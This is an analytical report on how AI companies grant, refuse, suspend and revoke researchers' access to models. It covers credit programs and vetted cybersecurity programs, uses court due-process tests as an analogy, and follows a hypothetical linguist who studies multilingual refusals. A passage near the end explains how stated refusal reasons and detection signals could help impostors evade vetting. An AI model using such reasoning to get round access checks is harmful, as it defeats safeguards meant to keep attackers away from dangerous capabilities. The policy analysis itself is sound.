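# Reasons, appeals and revocation when researchers seek access to AI models

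## What a fair decision on research access involves

AI companies decide who may use their models, for what purposes and on what terms. Researchers who study the models depend on these decisions more than most customers do, because the company that controls their access also built the product they are testing and can end a study by closing an account. An access decision grants, refuses, limits, suspends, revokes or restores a researcher's use of a model or dataset. Companies make most of these decisions, and governments and regulators make some. The fairness of a decision depends partly on its substance, such as whether the researcher really broke a rule, and partly on procedure, meaning whether the researcher learns the reason and whether someone with the power to change the decision will review it.

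### Why researchers need permission, and what they can get

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and test the model without an account. Other developers keep the weights private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a closed-weight model as one that outsiders can reach only through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to the company's computers) or something similar. Outsiders see the model's inputs and outputs, which is called black-box access.

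Plenty of research needs only a model's inputs and outputs. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that these may be enough to show whether an application discriminates unlawfully. But every account comes with rules, and normal research methods can break them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbids individual users to reverse engineer its services, extract output by automated means or bypass safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids instructing the model to produce harmful outputs "without prior authorization". Even comparing models may be risky. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine providers have terms restricting benchmarking, though five of the six only ban building competing products, a ban that a company could plausibly stretch to cover benchmarking.

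The simplest kind of access is an ordinary account, either a chat subscription or an API account. The choice matters because an API study can miss the consumer product's memory, routing and safety layers. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on chatbots that answer health questions, points out that researchers who test the consumer product in bulk run into rate limits and bot detection and have no reliable way to get permission.

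Research credit programs give approved researchers free or subsidized use, usually of models that the public can already buy. Anthropic tells scientists that they can open an API account without contacting the company first, and OpenAI holds credit recipients to the same usage policies as everyone else. A refusal of credits therefore doesn't change an applicant's permission to use the model, but the applicant has to pay full price, which a student with no budget may be unable to do.

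In a vetted access program, the company gives approved users stronger models or fewer safeguards than the public gets, so a refusal can stop the work altogether. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity of people doing security work, between closed and public release. Anthropic runs a similar program, and its approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the recipient to the uses named in the application, with continuing monitoring.

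A few organizations get access under an individual contract, often before a model's release. They may receive a version without refusals, or a view of the model's internal workings. They rarely get much time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A contract can also protect the researcher. When Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR study data on how people use Claude, it limited its review of their findings to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy (Anthropic, 2026), so the teams could publish results that embarrassed the company.

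Companies have good reasons to choose which researchers get access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest evaluator could plan a cyberattack with a model that never refuses requests, and NTIA concluded that the security and privacy risks warrant vetting.

### One project, from application to reinstatement

Ines Varga, a hypothetical linguist on a two-year university contract, wants to know whether a company's model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Hungarian and Welsh as in English. To test this, she has to send it several thousand requests that it should refuse. She applies for research credits, describes the requests on the form, and asks for permission to send them.

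The company now makes its first access decision. It can refuse, approve the whole project or approve part of it. Suppose it awards the credits without mentioning the harmful requests. Varga takes this as permission, but the enforcement staff never see her form and have no reason to think the requests were approved.

A researcher's university may also have to agree. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten academic access programs and found that nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access lasted. Lavinda also followed one award at a US university whose policy required a review even of free AI tools. After 18 days, the request for review had produced only an automated ticket. The term of the award may already be running during such a delay, even though the university caused it.

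In the fourth month an automated filter flags Varga's account. The flag only marks her traffic for attention, so it is not yet an access decision. If the filter also slows her requests, the company has limited her use and so made an access decision, even though no person took part. The next day the company suspends the account, which removes her access provisionally. Two weeks later it revokes her access permanently. Varga appeals, asking for a review by someone who can change the decision. A reviewer finds her application, sees that she had disclosed the requests in advance, and reinstates her.

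The company has now made four access decisions about her, not counting any slowdown: the partial grant, the suspension, the revocation and the reinstatement. Each could have gone wrong separately. Even after the reinstatement, the filter will probably flag her again within days if the reviewer still hasn't given written permission for the requests. If the reviewer had turned her down, that would also have been a decision, and she might have wanted to appeal it.

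Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, called companies' access decisions "ad hoc, opaque" and short of evidence. They asked companies to commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. That would have helped Varga at the start. But their proposal deals with groups of users, such as auditors or the research community, and her trouble began when a company misapplied its rules to one person.

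### Seven questions about a decision

Courts have long experience with officials who cut people off from something they rely on. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could end a person's welfare payments. Its requirements included notice with reasons, a chance to answer, an impartial decider and a statement of the evidence relied on. Each of these gives a question to ask about a decision on research access. Three more questions, about time, remedy and numbers, come from what tends to go wrong afterwards. All seven apply to a company, a regulator or a data archive.

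1. Notice: does the decider tell the person that it has made the decision, or is about to make it?
2. Specific reasons: does the explanation name the rule applied and the facts relied on in this person's case?
3. A chance to respond: can the person answer those reasons, and does that happen before the decision takes effect or only afterwards?
4. An impartial decider: does someone without a stake in the outcome make the decision or review it?
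5. A deadline: by when must the decision, or the answer to an appeal, arrive?
6. A remedy: what does a person who wins get back?
7. Decision statistics: does the decider publish how many applications, refusals, revocations, appeals and reversals there were?

An email telling Varga that she "violated our policies" would give her notice without specific reasons. She could not answer it usefully, because she would not know whether the company objected to the content of her requests, how many she sent, or something else, such as a login from abroad.

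Impartiality is hard for a company because its enforcement staff wrote the filter that flagged the researcher, and her results might embarrass their employer. US law does not require a neutral decision-maker at the first step. When an enforcement official makes the initial decision, a complete rehearing before a neutral person can be enough, according to EBSCO's *Procedural due process*, which cites Marshall v. Jerrico (1980). It is doubtful whether an internal review, in which the body that made the decision also handles the appeal, could count as neutral. In an independent review, someone outside that body decides.

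A researcher who wins an appeal and regains access may still have lost the experiment. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to delete the data in an individual's account when access ends, and the researcher may not have kept copies.

A low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that the original decisions were sound. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw studied US disability insurance and argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) takes up this point in its study of food assistance. If a company reverses ten bans a year, it may be banning very carefully, or it may have an appeal form that hardly anyone finishes. Only the other counts could help readers distinguish these cases, and even those counts would leave out people who gave up without appealing.

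### What binds a government and what binds a company

The constitutional right to due process limits what the Supreme Court calls "governmental decisions" that deprive people of liberty or property. Even against a government, a claimant has to show a liberty or property interest, which is why Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise lawmakers who want to license AI models to spell out what a developer is entitled to. A private company that closes a researcher's account doesn't owe the researcher constitutional due process, but it must do what its contract promises and what statutes require.

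The contracts give users limited protection. OpenAI may suspend or close an individual's account if it determines that the user broke its rules, the law requires it or the use could cause harm. Users can appeal through its support team, and unresolved disputes go to arbitration unless the user opted out in time. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the past year's payments, whichever is greater. Anthropic may cut off an individual "at any time without notice" if it believes the person broke the terms. It may also end a paid subscription for any other reason, with a partial refund. Separate business terms cover researchers who use an API. Anthropic's version, as excerpted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, disclaims liability for customers' losses from a suspension.

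Statutes can override such terms. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) assessed the terms of six AI services under EU consumer law. They found that all six providers could change the service without notice, and argued that the terms are potentially unfair to consumers. They looked only at consumer accounts, so their argument may not help a university laboratory with a commercial contract.

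Some contracts go further and leave a matter to the company's "sole discretion". In its terms for schools, Anthropic keeps the right to end access "at any time at its sole discretion if we believe there is misuse". The main question in a dispute is then whether the company believed there was misuse, whereas a clause that allowed termination for misuse would let an arbitrator ask whether any took place. Varga could therefore prove that her requests did no harm and still lose. Such clauses can also cover research findings. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lets the company decide at its sole discretion whether a reported flaw exists.

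Anthropic's usage policy lets the company act when it suspects a violation. OpenAI, in a passage of its usage policies that ConductAtlas reproduces, reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this necessary, and the word "reasonably" gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. California law, which governs both companies' consumer terms, also reads a duty of good faith into contracts, though it is uncertain how far that duty would limit an express grant of discretion. A company with a sole discretion clause can still give reasons and hear appeals, but the clause doesn't require it to.

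### Weighing how much procedure is enough

Each additional procedural step takes time and money and may leave a dangerous person with access for longer, so more procedure is not always better. The standard American method for deciding how much procedure is due comes from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). Eldridge had received disability payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a letter saying that he no longer appeared to be disabled, giving its reasons and inviting more evidence. He disputed part of the letter in writing, but the payments stopped. He went to court, arguing that Goldberg entitled him to a hearing before they ended. Two lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled against him.

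The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

On the private interest, the Court reasoned that a recipient who won in the end would get full back pay, though a decision after a hearing could take more than a year, and that disability payments, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. On the risk of error, it noted that these cases usually depend on medical reports, which doctors can submit in writing, and that recipients could see the whole file and respond before payments stopped. The two sides offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases were counted, and the Court treated the figures as relevant but not controlling. On the public interest, it cited the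 expense of extra hearings and of paying ineligible people in the meantime. The Court concluded that the Constitution did not require a hearing before termination, but Eldridge already had notice, reasons, a chance to respond and a right to a full hearing later.

The test is a useful analogy because anyone who applies it has to say what each safeguard is for. But it does not bind the company that suspended Varga, and no court would apply it to her account.

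The researcher's private interest is weaker than Eldridge's because she does not need API credits for living expenses and might be able to study a different model. But it is stronger in another way, because back pay compensated Eldridge in full, at least on paper, and nothing similar exists for an interrupted study. The company may have altered or retired the model by the time it restores her account, and she loses time on her university contract while she waits.

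The risk of error is considerable. The company has a perfect record of what Varga typed, which makes her case look as well documented as a medical file, but the record doesn't show her purpose. A linguist and a criminal can send the same request in Welsh, and the company can't tell them apart from the log. The Court thought written evidence worked badly where honesty was in question, which seems to favor a hearing for Varga. In her case, though, the reviewer could catch most of the error with far less work by reading the application she had already filed and sending her one specific question. The Court also held that procedure should suit typical cases, not rare exceptions. Most flagged accounts presumably do not belong to approved researchers, so a company could defend rough treatment of flagged accounts in general. That defense is weak for people in a research program, because the company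 has already identified them and can easily handle them separately.

When a company makes the decision, the public's interest in stopping misuse quickly is separate from the company's interest in spending little on support staff. Only the public's interest in safety deserves the respect that the Court gave to the government's side. The Court also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgments of officials whom Congress had put in charge of the program, and a company has no such mandate.

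On balance, the company could fairly suspend Varga first and explain afterwards, provided that the explanation was specific and the review was finished within days. But it would have no good reason to revoke her access before hearing her answer, since the suspension would already have stopped any possible harm and waiting would be very little burden. If she had been using a model without refusals, the case for immediate suspension would be even stronger. The case for a fast review would be stronger too, because she could not simply have opened an account elsewhere. A refusal of credits requires much less, perhaps a sentence or two of reasons and a date when she may apply again.

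## Applications for research credits at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic receives thousands of applications for free research credits every month, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, so a refusal of credits may be the most common access decision researchers face. OpenAI runs a similar program. Both companies publish a review schedule, but neither appears to promise applicants a reason if they are refused.

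### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

OpenAI grants up to $1,000 in API credits for research on responsible deployment, the risks of AI and its effects on society. The credits last 12 months and pay for any publicly available model. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be actively affiliated with a university or other research organization, or apply as a nonprofit that does research. They must also be based in a country where OpenAI offers its API. The company is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional support.

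Reviewers ask whether the proposal is relevant and fits the program's priorities, and they check that the applicant and the institution are genuine, to prevent fraud. The priorities are broad. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists questions about misuse, red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) and how models perform in languages with little training data. Ines Varga, the hypothetical linguist who tests refusals in Hungarian and Welsh, could reasonably argue that her work fits them.

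OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. If Varga applied in early April, she would wait until June for a review and then another four to six weeks for the credits, so she might start in August. She could check the status of her application in the online portal, but OpenAI warns applicants not to expect updates until the review window closes, when it sends them an email.

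OpenAI does not say in the FAQ whether it gives refused applicants a reason in that email. It tells researchers to submit a new application if their credits expired unused, they need more credits or they have changed universities. It doesn't mention applicants it turned down, though it sets no rule against their trying again the next quarter. The FAQ describes no appeal against a refusal, only one for researchers who have received a warning or a suspension and think OpenAI made a mistake.

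### Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program

Anthropic gives free credits to people working on AI safety and alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend). The standard grant was $1,000, though some grants were larger, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). The credits cover Anthropic's standard models, and the topic must be one the company considers high priority. Anthropic evaluates applications on the first Monday of each month, which should mean a much shorter wait than at OpenAI. In her September 2026 survey, Lavinda found no stated duration for the credits and no statement from either company of how it measures whether its program works.

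Anthropic is most explicit about refusals in a sister program, AI for Science, which offers larger sums of up to $20,000 over six months and, since August 2026, up to $50,000 per project. Anthropic says it receives too many applications to this program to respond individually to the ones it does not approve. Under the program's official rules, Anthropic chooses the winners in its sole discretion, its decisions are "final and binding", and it commits to notifying only the researchers it selects. The rules also cap its liability at $1,000 or the value of the credits it awarded, whichever is less, so the cap for a refused applicant is zero.

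Anthropic cites the number of applications in almost the same words when it describes the safety program, so a refused safety researcher will probably get no reply either. Anthropic welcomes another application once significant time has passed since the first. It does not appear to promise reasons or offer an appeal against a refusal, and the appeals form in its help center is for banned accounts.

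Because the review date is fixed, an applicant who has heard nothing two weeks after the first Monday can guess that the answer was no. But the application could also have been lost or delayed by a backlog.

### What applicants have reported

Several people have described this uncertainty on OpenAI's user forum. Madie applied in early May, heard nothing, could not tell whether OpenAI had refused the application or not processed it, and applied again. The thread *Research Access Program* describes an application submitted in early December and resubmitted a few days later with an organization ID. The portal kept showing "Submitted", the applicant received no confirmation, and a message to the address on the form bounced. *OpenAI Researcher Access Application Disappeared from SurveyMonkey Apply* describes an application that was missing from the portal when the applicant checked about four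 weeks after applying. A second person reported the same problem.

Some of this may have an innocent explanation. A reply in the last thread quotes a notice of November 4, 2024, in which OpenAI paused applications while it updated its processing systems. It expected to resume reviews that December, and it reopened applications on February 3, 2025. An application could easily have been lost in the changeover. OpenAI also now tells applicants to expect roughly what was reported, a status of "Submitted" during a review month. The dead contact address is harder to excuse. Still, the posts cannot show how common the problem is, because applicants who got a prompt answer had no reason to start a thread.

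Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) made similar observations in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which mainly argues for protecting researchers from bans and lawsuits. They wrote that researchers without connections at a company might never hear back, or might be refused without justification. They also reported a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped. They suggested that part of the cause might be a backlog that companies had assigned few people to clear. They drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, a sample they called imperfect because it left out researchers who had avoided safety work or lacked access to the companies they would have studied. Stanford HAI, the university's AI policy institute, repeated the charge of "unresponsive" programs in a policy brief, but the brief summarizes the same study and adds no new evidence.

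In an older form, *Researcher Access Program Application*, OpenAI warned that it would contact only the applicants it selected, but it now promises an email after the review. Anthropic used to ask alignment researchers to email a few links and two or three sentences about their plans, and in 2024 it promised to get back to them "within a few business days". The monthly review has replaced that promise. The 2024 complaint about unanswered applications therefore no longer matches OpenAI's stated policy, but it may fit Anthropic better now than it did then. The complaint about unexplained refusals still seems to fit both companies.

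### Is a refusal of credits a refusal of access?

A company could reply that refused applicants have lost only a discount, since they can still pay for the same models. People don't usually owe an explanation for declining to give a discount.

This is more or less right for a funded laboratory. If a professor with a large grant asks for $1,000 in credits and doesn't get it, the study goes ahead and the professor has lost only the hour spent on the form, so it would be silly to demand a hearing.

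The reply is much weaker for researchers without funds, whom OpenAI says it especially wants to help. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African projects that evaluated AI. Three of them used OpenAI credits, and all three came from Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on African languages. IrokoBench, which translated tests into 17 African languages, combined five short-term sources of support. AfroBench released a smaller version of its test so that others could run it more cheaply. Adan and colleagues concluded that losing access would have stopped work on the third project, Uhura. They rated all three teams as only partly independent because each relied on resources that a provider could withdraw.

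These three projects received their credits. A study of this kind would almost certainly miss a project that never began because a company refused its application, so refusals could do more harm than these cases suggest.

Researchers can look for money elsewhere. OpenAI has committed about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, and says it doesn't influence which projects the fund selects. But the fund's typical grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, so a master's student who needs $600 for API calls is unlikely to get the money there.

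The reply fails completely when the researcher needs something that is not for sale. Anthropic does not provide nonpublic or experimental models through its safety credits, and an ordinary paid account would not have let the three outside teams study Anthropic's usage data. Even a publicly sold model may be closed to certain work. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries, and that it was setting up a vetted access program for life scientists. A biologist refused entry to that program can't buy the same access, and so has a stronger claim to reasons than an applicant who is refused credits.

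Reasons also matter to applicants who can pay. A refusal might mean that the month's budget ran out, or that a reviewer thought the project was dangerous or the applicant was a fraud. OpenAI checks for fraud, and Anthropic screens science applications for biological risks. Without a reason, Varga has to guess which happened. She can pay and begin if the budget ran out, but she could lose her account by doing so if the reviewer objected to her several thousand harmful requests.

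The company is also in the awkward position of choosing whom to help study its own products. Longpre and colleagues worried about favoritism toward researchers who share a company's values. Adan and colleagues found that none of the commercial programs published its rules on what recipients may publish, although OpenAI directs applicants to a sharing and publication policy. When a company turns down a critical project without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether the proposal was weak or the company didn't want the research done. A stated reason could be false, but people could compare it with the published criteria and the projects that were accepted.

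### The argument from volume

The companies' best argument for explaining so little about rejections is the number of applications. Suppose 3,000 arrive in a month, nearly all are rejected, and a fair paragraph of explanation takes ten minutes to write. Writing the explanations would take about 500 hours, or roughly three employees working full-time, in a program that gives its product away. Many applicants would write back to argue, and fraudsters could use detailed reasons to make their next applications more convincing. If staff time is short, applicants as a group may be better off when reviewers spend it reading proposals carefully instead of explaining rejections.

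This is a good argument against individual letters, but not against telling people anything. Most of the work lies in reading the application and deciding, which the company has to do anyway. In its science rules, Anthropic says that credits go to the highest-scoring eligible applications, so its reviewers presumably score each one already. Choosing a reason from a fixed list would take them a few seconds more. The list could be short:

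- the applicant is not eligible;
- the topic is outside the program's priorities;
- the reviewers could not confirm the affiliation;
- the application is incomplete;
- the project may conflict with the usage policy;
- the project is eligible but scored below this round's cutoff.

Software could then send every refused applicant the date of the decision, the reason and the date of the next review. At ten seconds per application, 3,000 applications would add a little over eight hours of work a month. OpenAI would have even less extra work because it already emails applicants after its review.

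A coded reason gives the rule but not the facts, so it is less than a full statement of reasons. A code seems enough for $1,000 of credits. A company could also fairly use a vaguer code when it suspects fraud or a biological risk, though an honest applicant who received it would not know the specific reason.

An appeal seems unnecessary for credits of this size, provided that refused applicants know what to fix and may apply again at the next review. Reapplying is not quite equivalent to an appeal, because nobody has to reconsider the first decision and the researcher may have lost a quarter by then. But a full appeals process would probably cost more than most of the grants. Applicants still need a working address where they can report plain errors, such as an application that has disappeared from the portal.

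When even this is too much for the staff, they can post a public notice, which takes almost no work. PhysioNet, which shares medical research data, posted one in June 2026 after staffing changes slowed its reviews. *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) warned applicants to expect significant delays, said that PhysioNet was handling applications in the order they arrived, and listed steps that would help an application succeed. OpenAI's 2024 pause notice served much the same purpose for applicants who happened to see it.

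Publishing the number of applications and awards would also take little effort. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, asks whether each company has disclosed a protocol for granting API credits. As worded, that question doesn't cover how many applicants the company turns down. If Anthropic published the number of awards it makes each month alongside its thousands of applications, a student who heard nothing back would at least know whether that was usual.

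## Vetted access for security researchers

Security researchers cannot buy a substitute for vetted access, as they can for free credits, because the company does not sell the public a model that will help attack software. Much security work is "dual use". Someone who writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) may be proving to the manufacturer that the flaw is real or preparing a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore block many such requests by default and relax the blocks for people they have vetted.

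A refused applicant can also lose business. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), access to models now adds to the competitive advantage that security firms used to get mainly from talent, data and infrastructure.

### How the two programs developed

Anthropic began by choosing most of the users itself. In April 2026 it gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of large companies and the Linux Foundation so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic reported in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to more than 40 other organizations, and in June it added 150 more, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150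 more organizations* (2026).

Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which opened in April and relaxed the safeguards on weaker models. On October 6, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier.

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. The program is now called Daybreak. In August OpenAI added two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks on systems.

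### Applying to Anthropic

By early December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the tiers were as follows:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
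| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organizations | 25 | None |

Individuals can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are, so a freelancer who develops exploits would have to apply as a firm to get any other kind of access. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one strong credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for a publicly catalogued flaw. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. A one-person firm can't qualify this second way because it has only one tester.

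An applicant signs in to a portal and chooses to verify as a business or an individual. Individuals show a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Persona, an outside company, handles the check. Applicants then describe their work, confirm that they use certain security controls, supply any evidence the tier requires and accept the program's terms. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) described going through an earlier version of this process in September, after Claude's safeguards interrupted his work. His evidence included his blog and public profiles. He thought Anthropic was right to have the barrier.

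In July, Anthropic aimed to decide applications within two business days. In October its target was seven business days for all tiers, and by December it had set the separate targets in the table. It tells applicants whose review overruns that they don't need to reapply or contact support. Applicants who ask for a higher tier but qualify for a lower one can use the lower one while they wait.

In October Anthropic also named five general factors in eligibility:

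- whether the organization's main business is defensive;
- whether Anthropic can confirm who the organization is and what it does;
- the legal environment, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organization to hand over access;
- whether the organization mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which makes Anthropic more cautious;
- the tier, since requirements rise with the level of access.

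Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". It has not said whether officials can veto an applicant or only give advice, so a company that tests power grids would not know who had rejected it. Existing Glasswing members did not need new approval for current models when they moved into this tier, but a newcomer doing the same job has to pass the review. The existing members may already have had some government scrutiny, since Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes work with US officials on expanding Glasswing.

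### Applying to OpenAI

An individual applying to OpenAI must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, turn on a stricter login system and register a physical security key before the identity check begins. OpenAI warns that passing every step does not guarantee approval. Organizations fill in a form about their security work and the people responsible, and OpenAI verifies them separately. It considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It gives no target date for a decision.

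OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Daybreak Blue, which offers less than Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access. Blue users face the same safeguards as the public on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, whereas Defense Access includes Claude Mythos 5.2. Daybreak Red requires a separate approval, and organizations that have it need another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialized security model.

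### Conditions, monitoring and withdrawal

Both companies restrict approved users to authorized work and monitor their activity. By default, Anthropic requires participants to let it store their data, and staff may review sessions that its automated systems flag. Users may work on their own organization's systems and hunt for bugs independently, but they need additional approval to work for clients. Some penalties are automatic. For example, if an organization on the API has more users than allowed in one of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access until the number is back within the limit.

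OpenAI had trouble explaining its monitoring. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the company told members in the autumn it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. OpenAI's safety lead then said they could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

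Anthropic has described its power to withdraw access in at least three ways. In its September approval email, it reserved the right to "revoke or narrow" access if it determined that a user had gone outside the approved uses. In October it wrote "We may review, narrow, or withdraw a grant", without saying what would justify doing so. By December it had named a reason, activity that violates its policies, but it could now act "at any time in our sole discretion". A user who keeps to the rules is probably safer under the December wording than under October's, but Anthropic alone decides whether the user kept to them.

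The terms of the two programs might have filled these gaps. Applicants accept Anthropic's terms inside the portal and can download a copy, but the company does not appear to publish them. It has disclosed one of their grounds for removal, serving customers without permission. On its public program page, it promises neither notice before withdrawing access nor an appeal.

OpenAI publishes terms for organizations, the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which mostly add to OpenAI's powers. An organization commits a material breach if it gives false information on its application or fails to report a change. OpenAI may suspend or terminate access without a refund whenever it decides, in its sole discretion, that this is necessary to protect its services or business. If someone misuses the organization's access, the organization must also cover certain claims by third parties, and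 the usual cap on the organization's liability does not apply. The addendum has no clause on notice or appeals.

OpenAI's practice is better than this contract requires, at least in easy cases. A user who posted the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* received an email on July 7, 2026, saying that OpenAI had removed access only because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. The email was a proper statement of reasons, with both a rule and a fact, and it explained how to fix the problem. The user bought a plan and applied again, but the software kept prompting the user to try again without approving or clearly refusing the request.

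### The refusals that OpenAI would not explain

A security researcher at a large company applied to OpenAI as an individual, for research outside work. Persona accepted the researcher's identity, but OpenAI's website then displayed "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time." In the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the researcher writes that support staff said they could not find out what was wrong or escalate the case. A representative then wrote on the forum that staff could not override the result or give details, and that verification "does not support retries or appeals".

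The researcher replied that this made no sense because the website kept prompting them to try again. They had retried four or five times and got the same message, while a coworker on the same team had got through after a few tries on different devices. The researcher guessed that an accidental application through the form for organizations had caused the problem. The representative moved the discussion to a private support ticket, and the researcher later wrote that the problem remained.

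Anthropic had instantly admitted the same researcher to its own program. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's refusal came from a software fault or a clerical error rather than a real security concern, because the two companies may look for different things and the whole account comes from the researcher.

The representative was following official policy. In August 2026, OpenAI stated in its help pages that verification did not support retries or appeals. By mid-November it had dropped that sentence. OpenAI now allows another attempt if the verification process offers one, but it has not promised to review why the first attempt failed. If the account remains ineligible, support staff still cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

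Anthropic has gone in the opposite direction. In July, it said in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. Its October and December instructions no longer mention an appeal, though the form may still exist. In December, it told refused applicants that they could reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

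Seven days is a short wait for an applicant who forgot to attach a certificate. But if the reviewer misread good evidence, the applicant would be resubmitting the same documents and hoping for a different reviewer.

### General criteria and reasons in one case

Both companies publish what they look for, so applicants can learn which factors might matter, but not which ones decided their own case. The published criteria therefore don't explain individual decisions, though the companies could say that they do.

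Suppose Anthropic refuses Red Team Access to a testing firm with ten employees that does some work for the police in its own country. Going by the five factors from October, the cause could be the police work, the country, the tier or a failure to confirm who the firm is. The right response depends on the cause. If Anthropic couldn't identify the firm, it could send a link to the business register. If its customers were the problem, it could show that police work is a tenth of its revenue. If the country was the problem, the firm could do nothing to change the decision and should not spend more time on the application.

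Anthropic could also have made a factual mistake, such as confusing the firm with another of a similar name. The firm could not discover this from even a detailed list of criteria, because the list would contain no facts about the firm.

Anthropic's current instructions are more practical than the October version because they specify which credentials a testing firm should send. But they no longer list the five factors. If Anthropic still weighs a firm's country and its military or police customers, a firm could send every document on the list and still be refused for a reason the instructions don't mention.

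OpenAI's standard refusal message gives little indication of why someone was refused. It states that either the company could not verify the person or the account is ineligible, without specifying which. Three people who received it probably needed different remedies. The researcher in the forum case received it after a possible mix-up of forms, and the user whose plan had lapsed received it after buying a new one. The third person, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, had held access since April with a work email address that could not use the stricter login system. Support suggested a personal address, and the new account got the same message.

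### What an impostor could learn from a reason

There is a serious argument for not giving refused applicants reasons. Some of them are criminals or spies posing as researchers, and they would learn from the reasons what to change in their next application.

Giving a reason for a refusal can help an impostor reapply. An impostor who learns that the ID passed but the work history looked thin can keep the ID and invent a better history. The reason helps in the same way as a padlock dial that clicks at the right number. With four such dials, a thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 40 tries, compared with as many as 10,000 for a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened.

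Explaining a refusal can also reveal how a company detects impostors. Suppose it refuses someone because the account shares a payment card with an account it banned for writing ransomware. If it says so, that person and others who hear about it can use different cards to avoid detection. In Specialized Access, the information behind a refusal might come from a government agency, and disclosing it could expose a source. Anthropic might not be allowed to repeat it, and might not know all the details.

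Wrongly approving an attacker also does more harm than wrongly refusing a researcher. The researcher loses time and perhaps a contract, while the attacker gets help from a model that can find serious flaws in almost any widely used software. On this view, a company should accept quite a lot of unfairness to honest applicants to keep one attacker out.

A wrong approval may do less harm than this suggests. Schneier noted in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a security company had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, so a refused attacker may have other tools. A wrong refusal also does less harm for this reason, since an honest researcher could use the same public models. However, Schneier's observation dates from the first Mythos model.

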